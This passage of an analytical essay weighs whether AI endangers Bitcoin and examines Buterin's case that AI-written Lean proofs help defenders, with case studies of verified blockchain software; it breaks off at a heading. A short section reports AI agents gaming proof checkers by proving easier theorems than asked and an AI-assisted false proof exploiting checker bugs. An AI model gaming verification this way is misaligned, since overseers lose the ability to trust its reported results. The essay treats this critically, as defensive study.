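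Options have a similar problem. A put option that lets its owner sell bitcoin at $40,000 pays off if the price falls below that for any reason, so the odds traders calculate from the option's price include falls caused by recessions as well as by AI. Those odds may also be too high, because worried holders will pay more than the expected payout to insure against a crash.

Some invented numbers show how little a halving should change anyone's mind about security. Suppose you give a 20% chance that AI seriously threatens Bitcoin's security. You think the price has a 60% chance of halving within two years if it does, and a 33% chance if it doesn't. After a halving, your 20% should rise to

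(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.33) ≈ 31%

If the price never halves, the probability should fall to about 13%. Both changes are real but fairly small, and a report on what attackers had done would be much stronger evidence.

Matt Hougan, chief investment officer of the crypto asset manager Bitwise, made the related argument early in 2026 that a 45% fall in Bitcoin's price did not mean it had failed. He has an obvious interest in people agreeing with him, but he is right that the price can fall while Bitcoin still works.

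Bitcoin's price can also be high while the system is insecure. A Bitcoin client bug that could have let a miner create extra coins had been in released software for about a year when developers repaired it in September 2018. In the first three months of that period, Bitcoin's price rose from under $4,000 to almost $20,000. Investors could not react to a flaw they did not know about. An attacker who found such a flaw today might keep it secret, because a falling price would make the stolen coins worth less. So a Bitcoin price of $150,000 in September 2028 would not by itself confirm Buterin's view of its security.

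### Terms for a bet

Shapira and Buterin would do better with two bets, because they disagree about both a price and a technology.

For the price, they could use a seven-day average of a published index, so that one night's drop in thin trading doesn't decide the outcome. Shapira would need the average to fall below $40,000 before 6 September 2028. The December low would not have counted even if it had been $1,000 lower, because Bitcoin traded well above that low for most of the week. Without such terms, they could easily end up arguing, because ynet's headline already described the price as cut in half within a month.

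They would also need a rule about cause. An agreed judge could keep a list of announcements about AI and cryptographic or software security. If Bitcoin then crashed, the judge would compare the compounded losses in the week after each announcement with those at all other times. AI would count as the cause if the losses after announcements were larger. On the figures above, 31% against 26%, the December fall would narrowly qualify. This rule is crude because it would attribute to AI any losses from a bank failure that happened in the same week, and it would miss a slow loss of confidence. The judge should therefore be able to correct obvious mistakes.

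The bet on technology would not depend on the price. Shapira would win if, by the same date, someone used a method found with AI to compute a private key from a public key and steal bitcoin, or to create coins that the rules forbid. A panel of cryptographers could decide whether AI had found the method. This bet is closer to Buterin's claim, though he might want different odds for signatures than for hash functions.

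Suppose Buterin privately thinks Shapira has a 10% chance of being right about the price, while Shapira still puts it at 50%. If Buterin risks $70 against Shapira's $30, each expects to gain $20: Shapira because 0.5 × $70 − 0.5 × $30 = $20, and Buterin because 0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $70 = $20. They should hold the stakes in dollars, because a bitcoin payout would lose much of its value if Shapira wins.

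## The argument that AI-written proofs favour defenders

In September, Buterin gave few reasons for expecting AI to make software safer. He had explained his reasons at length on 18 May, in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026). He was answering people who think AI bug-finding will make "secure code (and hence trustless anything)" impossible. That wording comes from his X post, quoted in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026). A trustless system is one that people can use without relying on whoever runs it to behave well.

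### From cheap bugs to cheap proofs

The blog post *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) compares computer security to Bitcoin mining. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models kept getting further into a simulated company network as testers raised the models' budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. If that continues, owners can secure a system only by outspending attackers on the search for exploits. Buterin quotes this claim as an example of the pessimism he rejects.

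The owners may have to spend a great deal more, because they need to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has ten flaws. Its developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding any that is left. For a given flaw, the chance that the developers miss it and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. The attacker's chance of finding at least one of the ten is

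1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

even though the developers are much better at the search.

Buterin accepts that AI makes flaws easy to find. He adds that it makes code easy to write, much of it careless, so he expects more bugs by default. But the same models have become good at writing mathematical proofs, including proofs about programs. Software for checking proofs has existed for nearly 60 years but has remained niche, mainly because people had to write the proofs in exhausting detail. It took roughly 20 person-years to prove the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C.

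In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Yoichi Hirai, who has worked on program verification for about ten years, says he had long wanted to try a method from a 2013 paper for proving low-level code correct. He never did because writing the proofs by hand would have taken too long. He now lets AI agents write both the code and the proofs, and he can approve their work from his phone.

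AI-written proofs that are easy to produce are useful largely because people don't have to trust the AI. A small program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. A sound checker rejects a faulty proof immediately, while faulty AI-written code can run for years before anyone notices. Buterin concludes that a user needs to read only the statement that the proof establishes, not the code or the proof itself.

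If proofs ruled out nine of the ten flaws in the example, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 40% to 5%. If they ruled out all ten, a budget a thousand times larger would not help the attacker against that program.

Buterin's optimism rests only partly on proofs. He cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose developers argue that a program contains a finite number of defects and that defenders can now find them all. He points out that Mozilla's post never mentions formal verification. Safer programming languages, better testing and sandboxing (running a program with very limited permissions) had already been reducing vulnerabilities for decades, and he expects AI-written proofs to speed up that trend. He could therefore be right about security even if proofs turn out to be less useful than he expects. But defenders would then be searching for flaws again, and the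 developers in the example, who found nine out of ten flaws, still faced a 40% chance of a successful attack.

### How Lean checks a proof

Buterin introduces Lean, the proof checker most of this work uses, with a small theorem about the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The theorem is that every third number is even and the others are odd. A few steps prove this for the whole infinite sequence. The first three numbers are odd, odd and even. If any group of three follows that pattern, the next group must too, because odd plus even is odd, even plus odd is odd, and odd plus odd is even.

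The same reasoning works for a smart contract. If a rule holds when the contract starts, and no permitted call can break it, it holds after any number of calls in any order. A program is a mathematical object, so "no permitted call can break it" is a theorem that somebody can try to prove.

The developer describes the program in Lean and writes the specification as a theorem. The AI then writes a proof script, often using commands that search for routine steps. Lean turns the script into elementary steps, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks each one. If there is a mistake in the AI's reasoning or in a search command, the kernel should therefore reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem. *What is a formal proof?* explains that a proof covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only a few examples.

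The Ethereum Virtual Machine's addition instruction illustrates the difference. It adds two 256-bit numbers, so there are 2^512 possible pairs, far too many to test. Hirai's version uses 30 machine instructions to add the numbers in four pieces, carrying between them. Its specification requires the program to replace two numbers, a and b, with a + b. The proof that it does so for every pair takes 20 lines.

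Buterin also sees a gain in speed. Programmers usually write in languages that people can read, even though the resulting programs run more slowly. An AI could instead write fast machine instructions that hardly anyone can follow, then prove that they always give the same result as a slow, readable version. People would run the fast version and use the readable one to understand what it does.

### A transfer that creates tokens

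A simple token contract shows what a proof can catch. Its transfer function receives a sender, a receiver and an amount, and a developer might write it like this:

1. Read the sender's balance, and stop if it is smaller than the amount.
2. Read the receiver's balance.
3. Set the sender's balance to the first number minus the amount.
4. Set the receiver's balance to the second number plus the amount.

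If Alice has 100 tokens and sends 30 to Bob, who has 50, she ends up with 70 and he ends up with 80, so the total is still 150. But suppose Alice sends 30 tokens to herself. Steps 1 and 2 both read her balance as 100. Step 3 writes 70, and step 4 replaces it with 130, which gives her 30 tokens that didn't exist before.

She would gain even more by sending herself her whole balance, which would double it. Twenty such calls would turn 100 tokens into about 105 million.

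*Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) traces an $8 million theft from the lending platform bZx in September 2020 to this same order of steps. Two security firms, PeckShield and CertiK, had spent 19 person-weeks auditing the platform without noticing the mistake, according to *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo, 2020).

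To catch the mistake, the developer doesn't need to think of self-transfers. It is enough to state that a transfer must conserve the total supply, so the sum of all balances has to be the same before and after. Call the sum before the transfer S, the two balances that the program reads a and b, and the amount n. If the sender and receiver are different accounts, the new sum is

S − a − b + (a − n) + (b + n) = S

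and the rule holds. If they are the same account, the program's last write leaves a + n where there used to be a, so the new sum is

S − a + (a + n) = S + n

To complete the proof, the AI would have to show that S + n = S, which is true only when n is zero. The rule is meant to hold for every amount, so no valid proof exists, and the attempt fails at the self-transfer.

The specification has to refer to the sum of the balances. Many tokens also store the total supply as a separate number, which the faulty program doesn't change. The program would therefore satisfy a rule that a transfer never changes the stored number, and the 30 extra tokens would go unnoticed.

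When an AI fails to prove a program correct, it may have missed a valid proof, but it can often find a counterexample that shows the program is wrong. The tutorial *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How* describes a vault, a contract that takes deposits and issues its own tokens as shares. The author asked an AI agent to prove that no user's action could lower the price of a share. The agent gave up and returned a sequence of deposits and withdrawals that broke the rule. Rounding had left one unit in a vault with no shareholders, and the next depositor received shares at the starting price as if the vault were new. After the author changed the pricing formula, the agent proved the rule in about 150 lines.

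Finding the bZx flaw didn't strictly require a proof. Milo and colleagues found it by stating the supply rule and testing it on randomly generated calls, 10,000 by default. This takes little computation, but whether it exposes the flaw depends on how the test picks accounts. With ten accounts, about one random transfer in ten is a self-transfer. If the test drew from all of Ethereum's 2^160 possible addresses, it would practically never produce one, whereas a proof covers self-transfers however many accounts there are.

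The fix swaps two steps, so that the program writes the sender's new balance before it reads the receiver's. When Alice sends herself 30 tokens, the program now reads 100, writes 70, reads 70 and writes 100. The first write always lowers the sum by n and the second raises it by n, so the supply rule holds for every transfer.

### A true theorem about an unsafe token

The corrected program still lets a stranger take Alice's tokens. It doesn't check who is calling the function, so Mallory can call it with Alice as the sender, himself as the receiver and 100 as the amount. Alice's balance falls to zero and Mallory's rises by 100. The checker was still right to accept the proof, because the theorem is only about the total supply, which the theft doesn't change.

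The tutorial's token has this gap. The tutorial leaves out approvals to keep the example short, and the AI still proved the supply rule in about 60 lines. Real tokens keep a list of allowances, which record how much each owner lets somebody else spend. CertiK's *Formal Verification of ERC-20 Tokens* explains that a transfer on the owner's behalf reduces the allowance. The missing rule is roughly that a call may reduce Alice's balance only if Alice made it or had given the caller a large enough allowance.

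The specification also needs a third rule, that valid transfers go through. Without it, a program that rejects every transfer would satisfy the first two rules, because it creates no tokens and steals none, but it would freeze everyone's money.

| Program | Supply conserved | Only authorised transfers | Valid transfers go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both balances first, checks the caller | No | Yes | Yes |
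| Corrected order, no check on the caller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejects every transfer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrected order, checks the caller | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CertiK, one of the two firms that missed the bZx flaw, has a longer list of token rules that treats self-transfers as a separate case. But a list for ordinary tokens can't cover what is new in a contract.

Dexter, an exchange contract on the Tezos blockchain, had this problem. Other researchers had formally verified that its functions met their specification. Milo and colleagues show that in an early version a trader could still gain by splitting a trade. Selling 14 tokens and then 16 brought in 10 tez, the Tezos currency, while selling 30 at once brought in 9. Each call worked as specified, but the specification had no rule about sequences of calls. The developers fixed the flaw before deploying the contract.

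Buterin thinks no proof can remove this difficulty entirely. People call software "secure" when it does what they want and expect, and nobody can write all of that down as mathematics. He proposes stating the intention in several ways and having a computer check that they agree. A developer could write a slow, readable version of the token and a fast one, ask ten friends which rules a token should obey, and require a proof that both versions match and satisfy every rule. If one friend remembers authorisation and the code doesn't enforce it, the proof fails and somebody investigates.

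This works to the extent that people make different mistakes. If three people each have an independent 10% chance of forgetting authorisation, the chance that all three forget is 0.1%. If all three ask the same AI model for a list of rules, that chance may be closer to 10%. Buterin admits that ten versions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine could all be provably equivalent and share the same fatal flaw, although he considers this much less likely than such a flaw in one of today's versions.

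### The secure core

Not all code needs to be proved correct. Buterin expects software to divide into a small secure core and a much larger set of less trusted parts at the edges, which run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. The core controls those permissions and protects whatever would be disastrous to lose. Developers can let AI write edge code quickly and tolerate some bugs in it. They should keep the core as small as they can and use the extra capacity AI provides to make it safer instead of adding features.

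In a wallet, for example, the core could hold the private key and sign transactions, while edge programs fetch prices and display pictures of tokens. An attacker who exploits a bug in the picture software could show Alice the wrong picture but couldn't read her key.

The boundary between core and edge is hard to draw. Suppose an edge program shows Alice the payment she is about to approve. An attacker who controls that program could display "0.1 bitcoin to Bob" while sending the core a transaction that spends all her coins. Alice would lose her money even though the core worked correctly. The core must therefore display the recipient and amount itself, which is why many hardware wallets have their own screens. Each such addition makes the core larger and harder to verify.

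Buterin says the secure cores will likely include operating-system kernels, Ethereum itself, some hardware, and the systems that control connected devices. He thinks proofs are most useful where the goal is much simpler than the program. One example is the software for STARKs, a kind of short proof that some zkVMs produce. This software is very complicated, but its main security rule is short. If it accepts the claim that program P with input x gives output y, either the claim is true or someone has broken the hash function the system uses.

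He also argues for starting with these systems because developers can't rely on spotting an attack and repairing the flaw afterwards. If an attacker forged such a proof to steal money, the public record might contain only meaningless-looking numbers, and nobody could tell what had gone wrong or when.

A smart contract that holds $500 million is also part of the secure core for its depositors. Each of these contracts needs its own specification, and the vault and Dexter examples suggest that financial rules are hard to state completely.

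### The limits Buterin concedes

Buterin discusses several ways verified software has failed. One is that developers verify only the parts they can manage. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in partly verified cryptographic software, nine of them in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's main complaint is that users often can't tell which parts the proofs cover.

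Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who works on some of this software, defends partial proofs in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He argues that they rule out whole classes of error in large parts of a program, so human reviewers can concentrate on the rest. This helps, provided the reviewers know what the proofs leave out and examine it. A user who sees the word "verified" and stops checking may be worse off.

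Even a complete proof may not be about the program that runs. The proof in the tutorial covers a model of the token written in Lean, not the code a developer would put on Ethereum. Some tools translate real code into a form suited to proofs, but *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) found that one such translation could change details that matter for security. Hirai avoids this step by proving theorems directly about the machine instructions, though he must still assume that the processor, or the zkVM that imitates one, carries them out correctly.

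A specification can also leave out a whole kind of attack. Buterin's example is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number n, the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in general could also find the two primes, which is believed to be very hard when n is large. The proof was correct, but it also showed how to attack the scheme.

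With n = 77, an attacker can pick 9, square it to get 81, and send Alice 4, the remainder when 81 is divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, so Alice may decrypt it as 2. If she reveals that answer, the attacker subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, one of her secret primes. Rabin's theorem does not cover an attacker who can persuade Alice to decrypt a message the attacker chose.

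Hardware creates another gap, because a chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles. An attacker with access to the device can record its power use many times, guess one byte of an encryption key, and check whether the recordings that should show higher power under that guess actually do. A byte has 256 possible values, so a 16-byte key takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. Researchers have tried to prove that devices resist such attacks, but each proof assumes a limit on what the attacker can measure, and real chips leak information in ways those assumptions miss. This is a serious problem for a stolen hardware wallet, but it is less relevant to the fear that AI will enable remote attacks, since measuring a chip's power use generally requires being near it.

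### Whether an AI could fool the checker

The whole argument relies on the proof checker. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel flaw that could make Lean accept any false theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the flaw with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Exploiting it required running malicious code alongside the kernel, which Lean's recommended method for checking untrusted proofs already prevented.

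Three days later Ramana Kumar published a more worrying example, an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It was produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. According to the developers' account, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof combined two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

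The Lean developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. They now advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Having several checkers therefore helps for the same reason as having several Ethereum clients, but only to the extent that their developers work independently.

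Some false proofs are easier to detect. In *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits published a joke proof of the theorem. A function for cutting up text gave different answers in Lean's logic and in compiled code, and from that contradiction the firm could "prove" anything. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an optional shortcut that also relies on the compiler, and Lean lists that shortcut among the proof's axioms, the assumptions it makes without proof. So a user should read the axioms as well as the theorem.

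An honest proof about a token is unlikely to hit one of these bugs by accident. But an AI agent that has to keep trying until the checker accepts its work may find a way to satisfy the checker without solving the problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one they were given. Buterin saw Leanstral, a small model designed for writing Lean, do the same. The remedy is for a person to set the theorem's statement in advance and for a separate program to compare it with what the AI proved.

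These failures weaken the claim that people can trust a proof "whoever wrote it", but they don't remove all of the advantage that proofs give defenders. Developers can recheck old proofs with a repaired checker for little more than the cost of computer time, and one repair benefits everyone who uses Lean. A flaw in the checker also doesn't create a flaw in a program, so it helps a thief only if the program breaks its specification and somebody has accepted a false proof that it doesn't.

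### Expertise and old code

Few programmers can read Lean. Buterin shows his readers a fragment of a proof about digital signatures, expecting that they won't understand it. His answer to this problem is that AI can write the proofs and people need to read only the final statements, though he describes the final statement in the same example as barely readable. An AI could translate it into plain English, but the user would then have to trust the translation.

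The tutorial is more optimistic, and says any developer can learn to write specifications after a little practice. The rule that the stored supply equals the sum of the balances takes only one line. But it is easier to understand a written rule than to notice a missing one, and the token example failed because a rule was missing. A better reply is that specialists can write the rules for a common type of program once, and thousands of projects can reuse them. An unusual financial contract still needs someone who understands both the finance and the mathematics.

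Old code is the more difficult objection. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that most software now in use was never built to withstand cheap, automated bug-finding. Proving existing software safe can be harder than writing new code. Hirai notes that most of the work in verifying C or C++ is showing that a program never does something for which the language defines no result, such as reading past the end of a list. He considers it much easier to verify machine instructions written by the same AI that writes the proof.

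The secure core is a partial answer. Developers can put old code in a sandbox without proving anything about it, and replace only the parts that guard money or keys. AI could write the replacement and prove that it behaves like the original, but the replacement would then keep the original's mistakes, so someone has to decide which behaviour was intended. This approach also can't fix an unchangeable smart contract.

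### What the conclusion depends on

If the checker is sound and accepts a proof, then the program, as described in Lean, obeys the stated rule for every input. This part of Buterin's argument is a matter of logic, but the other premises are empirical.

Buterin's argument requires AI to be able to prove things about programs the size of a blockchain client, at a price developers will pay. The trend supports him. The tutorial's author had to guide an AI through similar proofs by hand six months before it managed them alone. Anthropic has since announced a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, as Trail of Bits mentions, so the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. But Fermat's theorem has a one-line statement that mathematicians had agreed on for centuries, and nobody has a comparable statement of what a wallet should do.

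The conclusion therefore also depends on people writing down the rules whose absence attackers would exploit, and this is its weakest premise. AI might help by proposing rules and searching for attacks that the existing ones allow. Attackers can run the same search, and where a rule is missing, attackers and defenders are back in the spending contest that proofs were supposed to end. Developers also have to run the code they have verified, and keep the core small enough to verify and strong enough to contain damage from the rest of the system.

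Another premise is that the underlying cryptography is secure. Buterin cites a theorem that an eavesdropper who could tell the messaging app Signal's secret keys from random ones could also solve a problem called decisional Diffie–Hellman. That problem is no harder than the discrete logarithm problem behind Bitcoin's signatures. If an AI found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, the theorem would still be true, but an eavesdropper could read the messages. Attackers could also forge Bitcoin signatures, and a perfectly verified client would accept them.

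The essay gives no estimate of how long defenders would need to verify or isolate the most valuable code, so it doesn't rule out a disaster before September 2028.

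## What verified blockchain software has achieved and missed

Several teams have tried what Buterin recommends on real blockchain code, some with AI writing nearly all the proofs. Their results test his premises that AI can prove useful things about such programs and that people will state the right rules.

### A contract of 86 bytes

In *evm-smith*, a developer describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a smart contract directly in the Ethereum Virtual Machine's instructions, along with a Lean proof that it stays solvent. The 86-byte contract lets users deposit and withdraw. It is a simplified version of Wrapped Ether, which takes users' ether and credits them with the same number of tokens.

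The theorem is that if the contract holds at least as much ether as it owes before a transaction, it still does afterwards. The hard case is a withdrawal by a malicious contract, which can request another withdrawal before the first has finished. Suppose Mallory has 10 tokens and the contract holds 100 ether. If the contract paid him before reducing his balance, he could answer each payment with another withdrawal and take all 100. An attacker used this trick, called reentrancy, to drain The DAO in 2016. Claude's contract reduces the balance first, and the proof covers any chain of such calls.

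Claude got the code and tests right on the first attempt, but the proofs took 30 to 50 sessions, and the developer often had to tell it to continue when it stopped before finishing. The proofs total about 24,700 lines. Of these, 6,800 are specific to this contract, or roughly 80 lines per byte of the contract. At that rate, a contract of 24,000 bytes, close to the size limit Ethereum set in 2016, would need about 1.9 million lines. The rate may not hold for larger contracts, because they have more functions that interact, but AI can now produce proofs of that length.

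The proof relies on five assumptions about the state of the blockchain, such as that the code is installed at the contract's address, and on two unproved axioms about the virtual machine. None of them concerns what the contract's own code does.

But solvency leaves the same gaps as the supply rule for tokens. A solvent contract could still let Mallory withdraw ether against Alice's balance, or it could refuse every withdrawal. The developer guarded against such mistakes by reading the code, which is practical for 86 bytes but much less so for 24,000.

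### A model of Ethereum's virtual machine

A proof about a contract needs an exact model, in Lean, of what each instruction does. The evm-smith project uses a version of the model described in *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) by Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company. Nethermind built the model with a grant from the Ethereum Foundation and does not mention using AI. Its engineers started from the Yellow Paper, Ethereum's technical specification, but followed the official tests where the two disagreed. The model passes 22,330 of 22,332 tests, and Nethermind considers the correct result for the other two unclear.

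This is a very good result, but the tests cover only some inputs, so any proof based on the model depends on the model's accuracy, which has been tested but not proved. The model also runs certain built-in functions, called precompiles, in ordinary Python or C code that Lean can't analyze. One of evm-smith's two axioms is that these functions leave all accounts unchanged.

The model describes the rules of Cancun, Ethereum's March 2024 upgrade. Ethereum had adopted two more major upgrades by the time Nethermind published its work. A proof about the old rules remains true, but somebody has to update the model and recheck the proof before it applies to today's network.

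### An unfinished block verifier

Yoichi Hirai's evm-asm, the source of the 20-line addition proof, is meant to become a program that checks entire Ethereum blocks inside a zkVM. AI agents write it directly in RISC-V, the set of machine instructions that most zkVMs imitate, so that nobody has to trust a compiler. The project also proves upper limits on how many steps a program can take, which helps developers keep a run within a zkVM's limits. For example, the AND instruction of Ethereum's virtual machine finishes within 17 steps.

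According to the evm-asm project's page, *evm.asm*, many individual instructions have proofs, but the code that decodes transactions and validates blocks has only tests. The project takes its block validation rules from its own Lean translation of Ethereum's specification. A proof that relied on this translation would not reveal an error in it, so the developers are asking outsiders for an independent version. They warn people not to use evm-asm for anything of value and are reconsidering the whole approach because a verified compiler might work better.

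### The bug in SP1 Hypercube

In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and Nethermind had verified "the entire core" of its zkVM, SP1 Hypercube. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* lists 62 RISC-V instructions that the proofs cover. On 20 May 2026, Gunton reported in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that SP1 mishandled one of the 62 and that only 51 had complete, correct proofs.

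SP1 records a program's run in tables, with one row for each instruction the program executes. Each table belongs to a component called a chip. A row for addition includes the two inputs, their sum and the address of the next instruction. The chip's constraints are equations that the numbers in every row must satisfy. The prover, who ran the program, fills in the rows, and the verifier accepts the resulting proof only if the constraints hold. If the developers forgot a constraint, a dishonest prover might get the verifier to accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

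Nethermind and Succinct set out to rule this out. Their theorems have roughly this form:

row satisfies the constraints ⇒ row matches the official RISC-V rules

This property is called soundness. The converse, completeness, is that every correct execution can produce a row that satisfies the constraints. The project did not try to prove completeness, which would have required reasoning about the code that fills in the rows.

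The bug was in JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to another address. A RISC-V processor adds a fixed offset to a number stored in a register, then clears the last bit of the sum. SP1's developers left out the last step and required the sum itself to be divisible by 4. Suppose the register contains 1000 and the offset is 1. The sum is 1001, and clearing its last bit gives 1000, a valid address. SP1 kept 1001, which is not divisible by 4, so the prover crashed. If the prover had continued, the verifier would have rejected the proof.

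The JALR theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by 4. The last bit of such a number is already zero, so SP1 agrees with the official rules despite the missing step. The theorem was true but did not apply to 1001. A comment in the code suggested that a newer version of SP1 would let the developers derive this assumption from the constraints. Deriving it would not have exposed the bug either, because the constraints reject the row containing 1001, and soundness concerns only rows that they accept.

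Ordinary testing did expose the JALR bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 official tests that Gunton ran, failing the one for JALR and the one for FENCE, an instruction that Succinct had never implemented. The proofs covered an enormous number of inputs but only one of the two properties, while the test suite happened to include a valid jump that SP1 could not prove.

The JALR bug could have made a valid program impossible to prove, though nobody could have used it to forge a proof. If Ethereum comes to require a proof for every block, one valid block that nobody can prove could stop the network from finalising transactions, as zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* explains. Gunton thinks the effect of this bug may have been limited, since compilers almost never produce such jumps. An attacker would control the transactions in a block but not the machine code of the program checking them, so that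 program would already have to contain a suitable jump. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

After Gunton's discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem in the project and judge whether its assumptions and conclusion made sense. This revealed mistakes in the proofs themselves.

| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
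| Control flow | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid inputs; two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six theorems relied on unfinished proofs; one instruction had no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

The contradictory theorem was about SLTI, an instruction that compares a number with a constant. Because of a copying mistake, the theorem assumed that the same entry in a row was both 0 and 1. Lean was right to accept it, but it proved nothing about SLTI because no row meets that condition. With the mistake corrected, the proof was straightforward and showed that the chip was already sound. Four of the unfinished memory theorems compared instructions that read two or four bytes with the rule for reading one byte, so finishing their proofs would not have helped.

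AI helped find these errors, which supports Buterin's hope that AI can help people check specifications, though Hicks gave the agent the JALR bug as an example of what to look for. The errors are not evidence that AI writes bad theorems, because neither Succinct nor Gunton attributes the original proofs to AI.

Even 62 perfect theorems would have left an important gap, which Succinct disclosed at the time. Each theorem covered a single row, and Succinct had not proved memory consistency, the rule that a program reads back the last value it wrote. Suppose a program saves Alice's balance as 70 and a dishonest prover makes a later instruction read 100. The row for that instruction could still be a correct execution of "read 100". An older version of another zkVM, RISC Zero, had a flaw that let a malicious prover forge any value read from memory.

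Testing also showed that the completeness problem went beyond JALR. zkSecurity ran the same programs on several zkVMs and compared the results with a reference simulator. One program added 7 and 3 and sent the result to register x0, which RISC-V fixes at zero, so a processor discards the 10. SP1 could not prove this valid step, even though its addition theorem was among the 51 good ones. zkSecurity found seven completeness and execution bugs in SP1, OpenVM and Pico, but none that let a prover get a false result accepted.

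Succinct has since rebuilt its proofs. According to *SP1 Lean*, the soundness proofs are now finished, and the project proves that the constraints in Lean exactly match those in SP1's code. It has added completeness proofs, though a few are unfinished. A completeness proof for the JALR instruction would have failed on the sum of 1001. The project still does not cover the entire zkVM.

### OpenVM's verified instructions and unverified library

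Nethermind produced a stronger proof for OpenVM, Axiom's zkVM, and this time the work covered memory consistency. *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (Sun, 2026) reports that Nethermind verified all 45 instructions in OpenVM's basic RISC-V set and found no bugs in the circuits, the constraints that define valid rows. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* explains how memory consistency is checked. A write adds an entry with weight +1 to a shared record, a read adds one with weight −1, and the weights for each distinct entry must sum to zero. If the prover claims to read a balance of 100 that nobody wrote, nothing cancels the −1 and the verifier rejects the proof.

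Five months later, Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, reported a critical flaw in an OpenVM library, found by the security firm zkSecurity's AI auditor. The library checked pairings, a type of elliptic-curve calculation used to verify Ethereum validators' signatures and many short proofs. The full calculation is expensive, so the prover supplies two numbers, c and u, and the library checks that

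f · u = c^λ

where f comes from the data being checked and λ is a fixed exponent. This shortcut works only if u belongs to a restricted set of numbers, which the library failed to check. A dishonest prover could choose c = 1 and u = 1/f. Both sides would then equal 1, whatever f was, so a forged signature would pass.

All 45 verified instructions could work correctly while running this faulty library, because the proofs guaranteed that OpenVM would execute the program correctly but did not cover the program's own signature checks. Axiom fixed the library by adding the missing check.

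In August the company extended its proofs to the circuits for the Keccak and SHA-2 families of hash functions. Sun (2026) describes in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* how AI agents wrote the proofs while a separate program checked that the agents had not changed the theorems. People still had to review the specification and the tool that translates the circuits into Lean. Hash functions suit this method unusually well because published US standards define the correct output for every input, whereas lending contracts have no such standard.

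Axiom used human review in addition to the proofs. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* records a two-week review that two consultants began in May 2026.

### The Move borrow checker

Move is a programming language for smart contracts on the blockchains Sui and Aptos. Before a contract can run, a borrow checker looks for references to data that may no longer exist. For example, a program might keep a reference to one field of a record, replace the entire record, and then use the old reference. A mistake in the checker could let an attacker publish a contract that uses such a reference to steal funds.

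In *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) designed a new checker and proved that the programs it accepts can't make such errors. One of them, Ilya Sergey, produced about 39,000 lines of Lean with Claude in 27 working days. Lean's developers estimate in slides that this would have taken five to six months without AI, which makes the work about four or five times faster. The paper's estimate is a person-year, which would roughly double the gain. Both estimates are educated guesses, because nobody did the same project without AI.

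People wrote the rules that the checker enforces. Claude wrote nearly everything else, including the model of how programs run and the main theorem, so Sergey had to make sure the theorem was the right one. He compared the checker's results with those of the existing Move compiler on 156 test programs and tested how 31 ran. Claude was good at routine cases and at repairing proofs after a change, but it often chose the wrong strategy for new kinds of theorem. For example, when it had to show that overwriting data left other references valid, it tried to prove something false. Failed proofs also revealed a mistake in the new design that would have caused it to reject some valid programs.

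The proof leaves out several features of Move, including permanent storage on the blockchain. It also covers only the Lean version of the checker, and Sui would run a separate implementation. The developers ran that implementation on all 292,141 packages published on Sui, and it accepted every one. This is good evidence that the new checker won't break existing contracts, but weak evidence that it would stop a dangerous one, because all those packages had already passed the old checker. The paper's abstract describes the new checker as having replaced the old one, but a later section on Sui states that the new checker was not yet in production.

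### What has reached users

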